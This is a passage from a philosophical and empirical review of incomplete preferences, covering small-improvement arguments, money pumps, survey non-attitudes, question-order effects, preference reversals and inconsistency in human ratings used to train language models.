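Her judgements conflict with completeness and transitivity taken together, and the argument does not show which of the three to give up. Raleigh thinks that settling this takes much more work. People who violate transitivity may be exploited through a series of trades, but the usual arguments for this assume completeness, so they cannot help us choose between the two conditions. Some philosophers also reject transitivity because of cases in which many small steps, each acceptable, add up to a bad result. Raleigh has a weak intuition that transitivity is more central to rational choice, and the game theorist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness was "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory.

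The objection shows that the argument does not refute completeness by itself. It helps a defender of fixed values less, because a utility function can match a person's ranking exactly only if the ranking is both complete and transitive. If the woman's judgements are reasonable, she has no such function, whichever condition we drop. The defender therefore has to reject her judgements, as Regan does.

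### Whether people make these judgements

Philosophers mostly took the judgements from their own intuitions. Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, tested them on people recruited online. They asked 99 participants to compare a successful career as a lawyer with one as an artist, and 42 answered that neither was better. When the researchers added two extra holidays to the lawyer's job, 33 of the 42 still gave that answer. A second group compared jobs at two law firms, and some ranked neither higher. But when one firm added the extra holidays, 85 per cent of those undecided participants chose it.

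The argument also depends on people judging the lawyer's job to be better with the holidays than without them, and only 20 of the 33 did. So 20 of the 99 participants made every judgement the argument requires. In a second study, on going out with friends or doing sports, about 17 of 105 did. Most of the others had ranked the options at the start, and might have been undecided about a different pair.

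Messerli and Reuter call accepting all three premises a failure of transitivity, but it violates a stronger principle than ordinary transitivity. Under this principle, anyone who prefers A+ to A and does not prefer B to A must prefer A+ to B. Someone with incomplete preferences can violate it without preferring one thing to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

In a follow-up paper, *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, Reuter and Messerli (2017) had participants name two drinks, events or university courses that they could not rank, then offered a 5 per cent discount on one. Between 37 and 51 per cent remained undecided. Of these, 6 of 21 people in the drinks group, 3 of 14 in the events group and 17 of 29 in the courses group said that the discounted option was better than the same option at full price. The researchers suspected that the importance of the choice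 explained the difference between groups, so they ran another study about living abroad, with an extra dollar a week as the improvement. Among those still undecided, 33 per cent agreed that the improved option was better than the original when the stay was for one year, and 52 per cent agreed when it was for 25 years. This difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Most people probably don't think a discount is worthless. When the researchers asked a separate group only whether the discounted option was better, between 85 and 91 per cent said yes. People who had just said that the discount did not settle their choice may have repeated their answer out of habit, or decided that the sum was too small to count. If they ignored the discount, their indecision is no evidence against completeness, because an ignored improvement would not break an exact tie either. The studies support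 the claim that some people make the judgements the argument needs, but not that most people do so whenever they find a choice hard.

The same researchers asked whether tossing a coin would be an appropriate way to decide, which Chang denies for hard choices. Just over half of the people with a hard choice between drinks or courses said it would be, as did 79 per cent of those with a hard choice between events. The rates did not differ significantly among people whose choice the discount had settled. In the study about living abroad, 75 per cent of all participants accepted a coin toss when the stay was one year, and 50 per cent when it was 25 years. Chang's claim is about what people should do, so a survey cannot refute it. But the answers weaken her objection to vagueness, because many people seem to think that it can be appropriate to settle a hard choice arbitrarily.

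To test incomparability, Messerli and Reuter also asked 71 people who could not rank law against architecture how many extra holidays would make them choose one of the two. The average answer was about nine. The researchers reasoned that if the careers were strictly incomparable, people would be choosing the holidays and not the career, so those who cared most about holidays should need the fewest. They found almost no correlation (−0.07) and concluded that the careers were roughly comparable. This is weak evidence, because someone who cares more about holidays should need fewer of them even if the careers are comparable. Neither view explains the missing correlation, which may only mean that the answers were noisy.

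### Many utility functions instead of one

A single utility function cannot represent incomplete preferences. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, point out that standard decision theory therefore gives no advice to people who have them. They think this is a fault in the theory, partly because people have finite minds and could not hold coherent preferences over infinitely many outcomes.

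Aumann showed in 1962 that a single function can still record the preferences a person does have, by giving a higher number to whichever option she prefers. But it also gives different numbers to some options she does not rank, so nobody could tell from the numbers alone which differences reflect her preferences. In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of utility functions can represent a person's preferences over lotteries exactly if they meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions apart from completeness, with continuity stated in a suitable form. She prefers one option to another only if all the functions in the set rank it higher. If the functions disagree, she has no preference between the two.

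Suppose the woman can score her options on each of her two values. Treatment in hospital gets 8 for continued life and 3 for dignity. Comfort care gets 4 and 7, and treatment at home gets 8.4 and 3.4. If *w* is the weight on continued life and 1 − *w* the weight on dignity, the totals are:

Treatment: 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 5*w*

Treatment at home: 8.4*w* + 3.4(1 − *w*) = 3.4 + 5*w*

Comfort care: 4*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − 3*w*

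Her values limit *w* to between 0.4 and 0.6 but do not fix it exactly. Each weight in this range gives one utility function in her set.

| Weight on continued life | Treatment | Treatment at home | Comfort care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 5.2 |

Treatment at home scores 0.4 points higher than hospital treatment at every weight, so she prefers it. Comfort care scores above both when the weight is 0.4 and below both when it is 0.6, so she doesn't rank it against either. These are the judgements in the small-improvement argument. A large enough improvement would put treatment at home above comfort care at every weight. For example, if it scored 9 and 4, its total would be 6.0 at the lowest weight and 7.0 at the highest, which is enough to beat comfort care throughout.

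She can also settle the matter without finding an exact weight. If she decides that life matters at least as much to her as dignity, only the weights from 0.5 to 0.6 remain, and treatment at home beats comfort care at every one of them.

The example also shows why it matters whether her values are incomplete or vague. If they are vague, each weight is an acceptable way of making them precise, and a claim about her is definitely true only if it holds on every weight. Hospital treatment is neither better nor worse than comfort care only when *w* is exactly 0.5, and treatment at home is no better than comfort care only when *w* is 0.45 or less. No weight makes both premises true, so someone who reads the set this way will reject the argument even though the numbers are the same. On either reading, it is hard to see how values too loose to fix a weight of 0.5 could fix the limits at exactly 0.4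 and 0.6.

Uncertainty about outcomes raises a further problem. Suppose she must choose between two wards, and a coin toss has decided which will give treatment and which comfort care, but she does not know the result. The east ward has better rooms, which add 0.4 to both scores whichever care she gets there, so its expected utility is 0.4 higher on every weight. Under prospectism, a theory proposed by the philosopher Caspar Hare, she considers each coherent way of completing her preferences, and all of them favour the east ward. Yet however the coin landed, one ward offers treatment and the other comfort care, and better rooms are not enough for her to rank them. Bales and colleagues hold that an act is permissible if, in every possible state of the world, its outcome is no worse than those of the alternatives. On their view, she may therefore choose the west ward. Hare's answer seems more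 plausible here, since the rooms give her a reason to choose the east ward and she has no comparable reason to choose the west. But anyone who accepts it has to explain why she should care about the rooms before she knows the result and may disregard them afterwards.

### The money pump

Defenders of completeness argue that people with gaps in their preferences can be led into a sure loss. Suppose the woman's form asks for treatment at home. A year later she changes it to comfort care, which she does not rank below treatment at home. The following year, after the home nursing service has closed, she changes it to treatment in hospital, which she does not rank below comfort care. Neither change went against her preferences, but she now has an option 0.4 worse than her first, whatever the weight. If the service reopened, she would pay a small fee to go back to treatment at home. Anyone who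 controlled the offers could then repeat the cycle and collect another fee. Bales and colleagues describe such a cycle, in which the agent pays about ten cents each time.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whom Raleigh cites, points out that this shows only that she is permitted to make the losing trades. She could just as rationally have kept treatment at home. Someone with circular preferences is worse off, because she prefers each new option to the last, so her preferences seem to require every trade.

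She can also protect herself by adopting a rule never to accept an option worse than one she has already given up. In the third year she would refuse hospital treatment, because it is worse than the treatment at home she gave up for comfort care. The cycle would stop with comfort care, which she ranks no lower than her starting point. Michael Mandler has studied agents who look back at their past decisions in this way.

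The drawback is that what she may choose now depends on options she no longer has. Suppose a neighbour has the same values, but her form has always asked for comfort care. If a doctor offers them both hospital treatment, the neighbour may accept it and the woman may not, solely because of a form she replaced a year earlier. Standard decision theory evaluates a choice by its possible consequences from now on, and these are the same for both women. The woman also needs to remember every option she has given up, which could be a long list. And if she refuses hospital treatment, her doctor might wrongly conclude that she prefers comfort care.

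These drawbacks seem tolerable for an advance directive, because she makes few changes and her old forms are on file. They would be greater for someone who makes thousands of small choices and forgets most of them. But the objection counts against the rule that she may choose any option that is not worse than the others currently available. It does not show that she should have had a ranking of life against dignity all along.

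### Inconsistency in repeated choices

Economists can estimate how much people lose through inconsistent choices. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) did so with data from an experiment that David Ahn and colleagues published in 2014. Their paper, *Ever since Ellsberg*, is mainly about how people respond to unknown probabilities, but it also tests completeness and transitivity.

Each of 154 subjects made 50 decisions about how to divide a budget among three accounts, with prices that varied from round to round. Each account would pay out in only one of three possible states. Subjects knew that one state had a probability of one third, but they knew only the combined probability of the other two. One round, picked at random, determined each subject's payment.

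Suppose a subject chooses portfolio X when she could have afforded Y, and in another round chooses Y when she could have afforded X with money to spare. The weak axiom of revealed preference rules out such reversals. The generalised axiom also rules out longer cycles, such as choosing X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Dembo and colleagues interpret a reversal between two portfolios as a failure of completeness, and a cycle that contains no such reversal as a failure of transitivity. They could distinguish these failures because their experiment had three accounts. With only two, any set of choices that breaks one axiom also breaks the other.

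Only 20 subjects, or 13 per cent, were perfectly consistent. The other 134 all had at least one reversal, and the median across all subjects was 4 reversals and 10 cycles of any length. Only 25 subjects, or 16 per cent, had a cycle that did not contain a reversal. Most subjects' inconsistencies were small. The researchers measured them by calculating how far they would have to shrink a subject's budgets for her violations to disappear, which gives the share of her money that she may be wasting. The median was 3.6 per cent, and three quarters of the subjects were at or below 7.6 per cent. In a matching experiment in which 168 subjects knew all the probabilities, the median was about 3 per cent, so unknown probabilities did not make people noticeably less consistent.

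The researchers interpreted their results as showing that incompleteness was far more common than intransitivity. But they inferred incompleteness from choices and did not ask subjects whether they had a preference. A subject with a complete ranking who misjudged a price or clicked slightly off target would also produce reversals, and such small errors would be expected to cause small losses. Subjects also had to choose a portfolio in every round, so the data do not show whether a subject had no preference between two portfolios or had one and failed to act on it.

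## Answers to questions people have never considered

Unlike the subjects in the portfolio experiment, people who answer opinion surveys can usually say that they have no opinion, and interviewers can ask them the same question again two years later. Political scientists have used both possibilities to study how people answer questions about matters they have never thought through. Many people give an answer anyway, which survey researchers call a *non-attitude* if the person has no opinion on the matter.

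### Converse's panel study

Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), analysed the answers of American adults who were asked the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The questions covered topics such as school desegregation, foreign aid, and whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 were on the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin each time. According to Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, a review of the debate that followed, the correlations between answers two years apart were between 0.3 and 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone had kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 that the earlier answers did not help predict the later ones.

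Converse rejected the explanation that many people had changed their minds, because the answers from 1956 predicted those from 1960 as well as the answers from 1958 did. If opinions had drifted, they should have changed more over four years than over two. For example, if the correlation over two years is 0.4, and the changes in each period are independent of earlier ones, the correlation over four years should be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Smith adds that the overall percentages hardly moved, so almost equal numbers of people would have had to switch in each direction.

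Converse proposed what he called a black-and-white model, in which some people have an opinion that never changes and everyone else answers at random. Suppose 30 people in 100 have fixed opinions and the other 70 toss a coin. Over two interviews, the 30 give the same answer both times, and so do about 35 of the 70 by luck, for a total of about 65. A longer gap between interviews makes no difference, because one toss has no effect on the next.

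Converse tested the model on the question about housing and electric power. He expected it to fit best there because the issue was remote from most people's lives, and nothing had happened between the interviews that was likely to change the minds of those who had a view. The fit was nearly perfect, and it implied that less than a fifth of the electorate had a real opinion. The other questions fitted less well, which he attributed to a small group of people who had genuinely changed their minds. He concluded that large parts of the public had no meaningful beliefs even on issues that politicians had fought over for years. He thought politicians were much steadier, and estimated that nine in ten members of Congress would keep the same position for two years. He had no panel of politicians, so he inferred this from how well their answers matched their votes.

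### Opinions on laws nobody has heard of

Converse inferred from the pattern of answers that people were making them up. Other researchers tested this more directly by asking about things their respondents could hardly know. *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes two cases in which Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked for views on proposed laws that few people, if any, would have heard of. About 30 per cent gave an opinion. This fell to 10 per cent or less when the interviewers offered "no opinion" as an answer. George Bishop and colleagues reported similar findings for an issue they had invented.

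So at least two thirds of the opinions disappeared once people had an easy way to decline. About 70 per cent of people admitted they had no opinion even when nobody invited them to. Someone who has never heard of a bill may also guess its purpose from the question and approve of that purpose. We then learn something about her from her answer, but not that she had a view of the bill.

People also invent opinions on more familiar topics. Offering "don't know" as an answer usually raises the share of people who choose it by 20 to 25 percentage points. An experiment on the 1978 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults, asked people how liberal or conservative they were. When the question offered "don't know", 22.4 per cent gave that answer, compared with 4.7 per cent when it did not. Smith also cites a 1956 study of opinions on four public issues in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois.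 Between 62 and 83 per cent of the people who did not know a basic fact about an issue still had an opinion on it.

Ignorance of the relevant facts is weaker evidence of a non-attitude than it may seem. In a Gallup survey that Smith describes, 96 per cent of Americans had an opinion on how important it was to balance the federal budget. A quarter of them did not know whether it was balanced, and only 3 per cent knew roughly how large the deficit was. But someone might firmly believe that governments should not spend more than they collect without knowing what their own government spends. That person has a settled value but lacks the facts needed to apply it.

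### Error around a real attitude

Several critics thought Converse's questions were like a bathroom scale that gives a different reading every morning although the person's weight has not changed. As Smith recounts, John Pierce and Douglas Rose argued in 1974 that people's attitudes stay much the same while their answers fluctuate with passing influences and the limits of the questions. Christopher Achen reanalysed the panel in 1975 and concluded that the error was "primarily a fault of the instruments not the respondents". Robert Erikson reanalysed it again in 1979 and rejected the black-and-white model, at least as a literal description.

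The dispute was hard to settle because a population without any coin tossers can produce the same results as one with many. If everyone has an unchanging leaning to one side, and gives the answer that matches it with a probability of 0.774 at each interview, the chance of being on the same side twice is 0.774² + 0.226² = 0.65, or 13 in 20, however long the gap. The chance is the same in a population with 30 fixed opinions and 70 coin tossers in every hundred. A third interview does not help to tell the two populations apart, since 47.5 per cent of people in each would be on the same side all three times. The good fit that Converse found is therefore weaker evidence for random answers than it looks.

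If the questions are at fault, asking several about the same subject and averaging the answers should help, because some of the errors will cancel. Let *r* be the correlation over time for a single question. If *k* questions measure the same attitude equally well, and the errors on each are independent, the correlation for their average is

*kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

Psychologists call this the Spearman–Brown formula. Applied to the range of correlations in Converse's panel, it gives:

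| Number of questions averaged | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.4 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

Opinions that looked close to random become very stable when answers to ten questions are averaged, but this does not show that everyone had an attitude all along. Suppose that 40 per cent of people have fixed opinions and the other 60 per cent answer every question by tossing a coin. The coin tossers' averages will lie near the middle, while each of the others will always be at the same end. The correlation will rise from 0.4 for single questions to 0.87 for ten-question averages, as in the table. High stability after averaging therefore shows that some people hold real attitudes and that single questions measure them badly. We would need to look at individuals to find out how many people hold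 them.

Averaging also changes what the researcher is measuring. A woman's answers to ten questions about housing, electricity, medicine and jobs may show that she consistently wants the government to do less, without showing that she had a view of the electricity bill. Her broad attitude could be stable and still leave open what she thinks of a particular measure, as an underspecified value would.

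Converse had considered the objection that the questions were bad. In the interviews, he found people who had raised a subject unprompted, and their answers to the standard questions on it were much more stable than average. He argued that a question cannot simply be unreliable if it works well for people who care about the subject and fails for people who don't. This seems right, but it also fits a moderate version of the critics' view, in which less interested people have real but weak leanings that a poorly worded question easily obscures. Smith thinks both camps drew too sharp a line between attitudes and non-attitudes. In his view the difference is one of degree, and it is unclear which term fits the honest reaction of someone who understands a question but has never thought about it. He also warns that anyone who assumes a stable attitude behind every answer will treat all variation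 as error, so no amount of variation could be evidence against the assumption.

### Where answers stay the same

People's party identification was far more stable in the panel than their position on any policy. Converse found this ironic, because people usually think of a party as a means to the policies they want, and they expect ends to be more stable than means. Among the policy questions, answers were most stable on school desegregation and fair treatment of black Americans at work, followed closely by guaranteed jobs. Answers about foreign aid were less stable, and those about housing and electric power were the least stable. Converse's explanation was that nearly everyone has feelings about jobs and familiar social groups, while most people think about the proper division of labour between government and business only when an interviewer asks.

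Converse also found that different people had settled opinions on different subjects. Someone might have a firm view on race policy but none on foreign aid. He called the people with real opinions on an issue its *issue public*. The number of people who belonged to all eight of the issue publics he examined was higher than chance would predict, as was the number who belonged to none, but most people belonged to a scattered few.

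If this is right, a person can have stable values on some questions and not on others. The woman with the advance directive has said for thirty years that she doesn't want a stranger to feed her, and we would expect her to say the same next year. Her answer about pneumonia in severe dementia may be less stable, like an answer about electric power. Her stable concerns may not determine that answer, so they may not be enough to save the fixed-values model.

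### The two questions about reporters

Random errors tend to cancel out in a large group, so they cannot explain why two similar groups answer the same question very differently. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, trace the most famous example to a 1948 survey that Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley published in 1950. When interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should let in communist reporters to send news back to their own countries, 37 per cent said yes. In another group, 73 per cent said yes after first being asked whether a communist country like Russia should let in American reporters. Retellings often date the survey to 1950 and give the lower figure as 36 per cent. They also report that 90 per cent wanted American reporters admitted to the Soviet Union when that question came first, and 66 per cent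 when it came second.

If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 36 people in 100 would have answered the question about communist reporters differently had they heard the questions in the other order. The usual explanation is a norm of evenhandedness. Someone considering only communist reporters may think mainly of her distrust of them. If she has just said that American reporters should be let in, she notices that refusing the same to the other side would be unfair. The effect occurs only if she accepts the norm, likes one side better than the other, and does not think of the norm until the second question.

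In *Conditional Order Effects*, Smith (1982) found further support for this explanation in a later version of the experiment. Asking about Russian reporters first made people less willing to demand entry for Americans, but only if they had refused to admit the Russians. People seem to have been applying a principle of fairness to the answer they had just given.

The effect also occurs with other pairs of opponents. In 1947, Gallup asked whether labour unions and businesses should be allowed to contribute to political campaigns. Support for business contributions was 14 per cent when that question came first and 24 per cent when it followed the one about unions, while support for union contributions fell from 23 to 16 per cent when that question came second. Stark and colleagues repeated the experiment between 2013 and 2015. In the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Britain, where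 people still favoured one over the other, as the explanation requires, asking about businesses second raised support by roughly four to six points. The researchers had thought that better-educated people might be less susceptible, because they would think of the norm without prompting, but education made no difference.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that values are independent of how someone elicits them, because the second group learned nothing new about communist reporters. Even if everyone had a settled view of how much fairness matters against national security, and the first group failed to consult all of it, the second group's 73 per cent is not obviously closer to that view than the first group's 37 per cent, since a person reminded of fairness may forget about spies. The experiment suggests that people had at least two genuine values that bore on the question,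 but it gives no evidence that most of them had already decided how to weigh the two.

### Answering from whatever comes to mind

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) model both kinds of instability, over time and with the form of the question. They find it implausible that most people have opinions as specific as typical survey questions. They assume that most people are internally conflicted over most political issues and answer from whatever ideas come to mind at that moment. Zaller calls these ideas *considerations*, meaning anything that might incline a person to one side.

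Suppose a voter has ten considerations about foreign aid, six in favour and four against. When an interviewer asks her view, three of the ten come to mind at random, and she goes with the majority of the three. She will then support aid two times out of three. If we interview her twice, the chance that she takes the same side both times is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9, or 56 per cent. This is barely above the 50 per cent we would expect if she answered by tossing a coin, even though her considerations haven't changed. Suppose instead that an earlier question reminds her of one of her four objections, so that it is sure to be among the three. The chance that she supports aid then falls from 67 to 42 per cent.

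On this model, someone can give unstable answers without having either a non-attitude or a fixed opinion that the survey measures badly. Her considerations are real, but it would be misleading to say that her true opinion is mild support because she has six points in favour and four against. A single objection might matter more to her than all six points in favour, and she may never have asked herself whether it does. *Belief accessibility and context effects in attitude measurement* gives a similar account of memory. People often have many complicated beliefs about an issue and retrieve only some of them. The beliefs that come to mind most easily are overrepresented, and earlier questions affect which ones these are.

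The model is less convincing for people who have made up their minds. If someone's brother died for lack of a kidney, her opinion on organ donation probably won't depend on which considerations happen to come to mind. Zaller later accepted that his theory of opinion had left out some important cases, including the issue publics that Converse described and people who vote by the interests of their group. He thinks these people's attitudes are harder to shape than the model suggests, and that people may be unable to express them to an interviewer. If so, people can give vague survey answers even when they have definite attitudes.

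### What the interviewer adds

An interviewer who asks what a person thinks may also help her form the opinion she reports. Fischhoff and colleagues write that people who have to work out what they want look for cues in a world that may be indifferent, helpful or manipulative. An advertiser and a counsellor can use the same cues for different purposes. People are more likely to learn what they want when they better understand what is influencing them.

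*Knowing What You Want* describes how questioning people can go wrong when their values are poorly formulated. A confusing question adds random error, and a question that hints at the right answer adds systematic error. Questioning can also produce unduly extreme judgements by making a vague opinion look clear and coherent. Someone who later relies on her answer may act when she should have been cautious, or fail to notice that her view needed more thought.

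Even a plain list of answers can greatly influence what people say they prefer. Schuman and Presser asked people what they would most prefer in a job. Kalton and Schuman report that when one group chose from a list of five things, 59.1 per cent picked important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. In a second group, who answered in their own words, only 21.3 per cent gave an answer that the researchers counted as equivalent. The share choosing chances for advancement was 17.2 per cent in the first group but only 1.8 per cent in the second. Nearly 60 per cent of the second group named something that was not on the list, such as pleasant work or liking the job.

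Part of the difference arose because the list left out what many people wanted. Some differences remained even after the researchers wrote a better list, based on what people had said in their own words. People who chose accomplishment were not necessarily wrong, since the list may have reminded them of something they do care about. But most working adults have had reason to think about what they want from a job. If how a question is asked matters this much on such a familiar topic, it probably matters more for the woman's form, which asks about a condition she has never been in.

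Her doctor cannot avoid the problem by staying neutral, because any form has to word and order its questions somehow. He could ask her about pneumonia twice, once after a question about dignity and once after a question about her grandchildren. If her answers differed, he could tell her, and she would at least know she had not settled the matter.

### Ratings used to train language models

Developers of AI systems also rely on people's answers to unfamiliar questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, human annotators rate or compare a language model's answers. A second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of these judgements are not genuine preferences, and that researchers should check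 for this before deciding how to combine them.

Some annotators in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbots' answers, rated the same thing, or nearly the same thing, more than once. Researchers found 683 such pairs of ratings. In 136 of them, or 20 per cent, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The prompt and the answer were exactly the same in 44 of these 136 pairs. One annotator rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model.

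The researchers sorted the 44 cases by their likely cause. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, because nothing in the material gave anyone a reason to prefer one score to another. They classed 14 as preferences the annotator had formed on the spot, such as the ratings of an answer about Kanye West that could seem either balanced or evasive. Four looked like mistakes in doing the task. Only one seemed to come from a real attitude that had not yet settled.

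In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7 per cent of cases, an annotator's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Inconsistent annotators also tended to rate requests as less harmful, with the more consistent half giving scores about 13 points higher on average. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of requests, so the inconsistencies had not cancelled out. Age, politics and personality were weak predictors of inconsistency, and the problem persisted among people who passed attention checks.

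It is less clear that the inconsistent annotators lacked preferences. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, but they had chosen those cases because the scores conflicted, so we can infer little about how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement of whether a greeting gives people anything to have a preference about. They accept that someone who chooses one answer over another 75 per cent of the time may have a weak preference worth recording. Consistent ratings can also mislead. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will pass tests of consistency while answering different questions.

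The figure of 18.6 per cent has a similar weakness. Anyone who rates almost every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict annotators may look consistent partly because the scale stops at 100. Removing inconsistent annotators would then remove many lenient ones, some of whom may sincerely think that the requests are fairly harmless. The flipped verdicts show that the result depends heavily on whose ratings count, but they don't show that the remaining ratings are closer to what people value. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether this filtering produces better models.

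The ratings of the reactor requests may not reflect unstable values. The version that got 0 asked for a plan to maximise the reactor's power output while suppressing automatic shutdowns, and the annotator may not have realised how dangerous that would be. If so, he misjudged the request, and his view of sabotaging reactors could have been the same both times.

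## Preferences formed while asking and choosing

People know little about the subjects of many survey questions, so their answers may be unstable because they lack facts as well as because their values are unsettled. To help rule out missing facts, psychologists have asked simpler questions, such as which of two bets a person would rather play when she knows all the odds and prizes. People's answers still depended on how the researchers asked. Many psychologists concluded that people often form a preference while they answer or choose, instead of retrieving one they already hold, and they call this *preference construction*.

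Slovic introduces the idea with a story from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler about three baseball umpires. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, and the second calls them as they are. The third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". On the first view, values exist, like body temperature, and people report them as well as they can, perhaps with some bias. On the second, people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. On the third, people commonly construct their values when someone asks about them. Tversky and Thaler thought the evidence fitted the third view best.

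The fixed-values model is compatible with the views of the first two umpires. The woman with the advance directive could have a definite ranking of treatment and comfort care whether or not she reports it accurately. The third umpire's view rules out a ranking that exists before she answers, but that view is easy to exaggerate. A pitch follows a definite path before anyone calls it a strike, and the woman cares about life and dignity before she sees the form. She may lack only an overall preference until she answers.

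### Preference reversals

In 1973 Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic reported an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers considered pairs of bets such as this one, with chips worth 25 cents each:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Chance of losing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 11/12 | 12 chips | 1/12 | 24 chips |
| $ bet | 2/12 | 79 chips | 10/12 | 5 chips |

The P bet offers a high probability of winning and the $ bet a large prize. On average they pay the same:

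P bet: 11/12 × 12 − 1/12 × 24 = 11 − 2 = 9 chips

$ bet: 2/12 × 79 − 10/12 × 5 = 158/12 − 50/12 = 9 chips

Each gambler chose one of the bets, and later named the lowest price at which he would sell each. About half chose the P bet. But about 88 per cent put a higher price on the $ bet, including 87 per cent of those who had chosen the P bet. This last group preferred the P bet when choosing and the $ bet when setting prices, which psychologists call a *preference reversal*. It violates procedure invariance, because only the way of asking had changed.

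Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people use the same information differently in the two tasks. When they choose, they attend mainly to the chances of winning and losing. When they price an attractive bet, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, but they adjust imprecisely and the price stays too close to the prize. Suppose a gambler adjusts only four fifths of the way to the bet's average payout. For the P bet, she starts at 12 chips and should come down by 3, but comes down by 2.4, so her price is 9.6. For the $ bet, she starts at 79 and should come down by 70, but comes down by 56, so her price is 23. She asks more than twice as much for the $ bet, but when she chooses, she compares an 11/12 chance of winning with a 2/12 chance and takes the P bet.

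Later experiments supported a more general version of this explanation, the compatibility hypothesis, which says that people give more weight to a feature of an option if it is on the same scale as their answer. Prices and cash prizes are both amounts of money. When researchers replaced the cash with prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's pass to the local cinemas, reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent. The hypothesis also predicts reversals without gambling. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. When asked to choose, 74 per cent took the sooner payment, but people put a higher price on the later one 75 per cent of the time.

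A reversal might instead mean that the gambler's preferences are circular. If her prices are accurate, she is indifferent between the $ bet and 23 chips, and between the P bet and 9.6 chips. She prefers 23 chips to 9.6, so she should prefer the $ bet, yet she chose the P bet. Alternatively, her prices may not match her choices, and she would take 23 chips over the $ bet if offered both. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found a way to separate these cases. Only 10 per cent of the reversals were circular, and the other 90 per cent were failures of procedure invariance. By far the most common cause was that people overpriced the bet with the larger prize. "Overpriced" here means only that the price was too high to fit their choices, not that choices reveal a true preference and prices distort it.

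Economists at first suspected that the psychologists had made a mistake. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments designed to discredit the finding as it applied to economics. They controlled for many possible flaws, including the fact that the earlier experimenters were psychologists, and were surprised that the reversals persisted. Others raised the stakes and got similar results. In the 1990s, two teams eliminated reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback, and paid heavily for being inconsistent. But a person who pays for every inconsistency has a reason to become consistent even if she had no ranking to begin with, so these results do not show that the traders were discovering a ranking they already had.

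The compatibility hypothesis suggests a problem for the advance directive. On one form, the woman might choose between treatment and comfort care, and on another she might state how many extra months of life would make the treatment worth having. The second answer is in months, so she would probably give more weight to how long she would live, and less to dignity, than if she chose between the two options.

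### Arbitrary first prices

People can also give a series of orderly answers that rest on an arbitrary first one. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes an experiment in which 55 business students were shown six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, the students first said whether they would pay a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing that their answers might commit them to buying one of the products. The fifth of students with the lowest digits offered an average of $16 for the keyboard, and the fifth with the highest offered $56. Yet over 95 per cent valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better of two wines above the other.

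The researchers suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose someone would pay between $5 and $30 for an ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. If the first question is whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary wine, her values do not determine the answer. But once she says yes, she has to price the rare wine above $25. Her later answers will be consistent with the first, and an observer who sees them all may conclude that she knew from the start what the wines were worth to her.

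To rule out ignorance of the product as an explanation, the researchers used an unpleasant noise that people could hear before pricing it. After listening to it for 30 seconds, one group considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and another whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for 10, 30 or 60 seconds of the noise, in nine rounds. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average, and the 50-cent group asked for 60 cents. Both groups asked for more when the noise was longer, and in similar proportions. The difference between the groups did not shrink over the nine rounds. When other participants bid against each other in small groups, the bids within each group became more alike, but they settled around that group's arbitrary starting level.

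In a test with three different noises, the first price people considered affected how much they asked for at the end more than the price they had just heard, even though the first price had come with a different noise. One group considered prices of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in that order, and another considered them in reverse. For the last noise, the group that had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, and the group that had started at 90 asked for 63. This counts against the explanation that people took the suggested price as a hint about how bad the noise was, because later hints should then have counted as much as the first.

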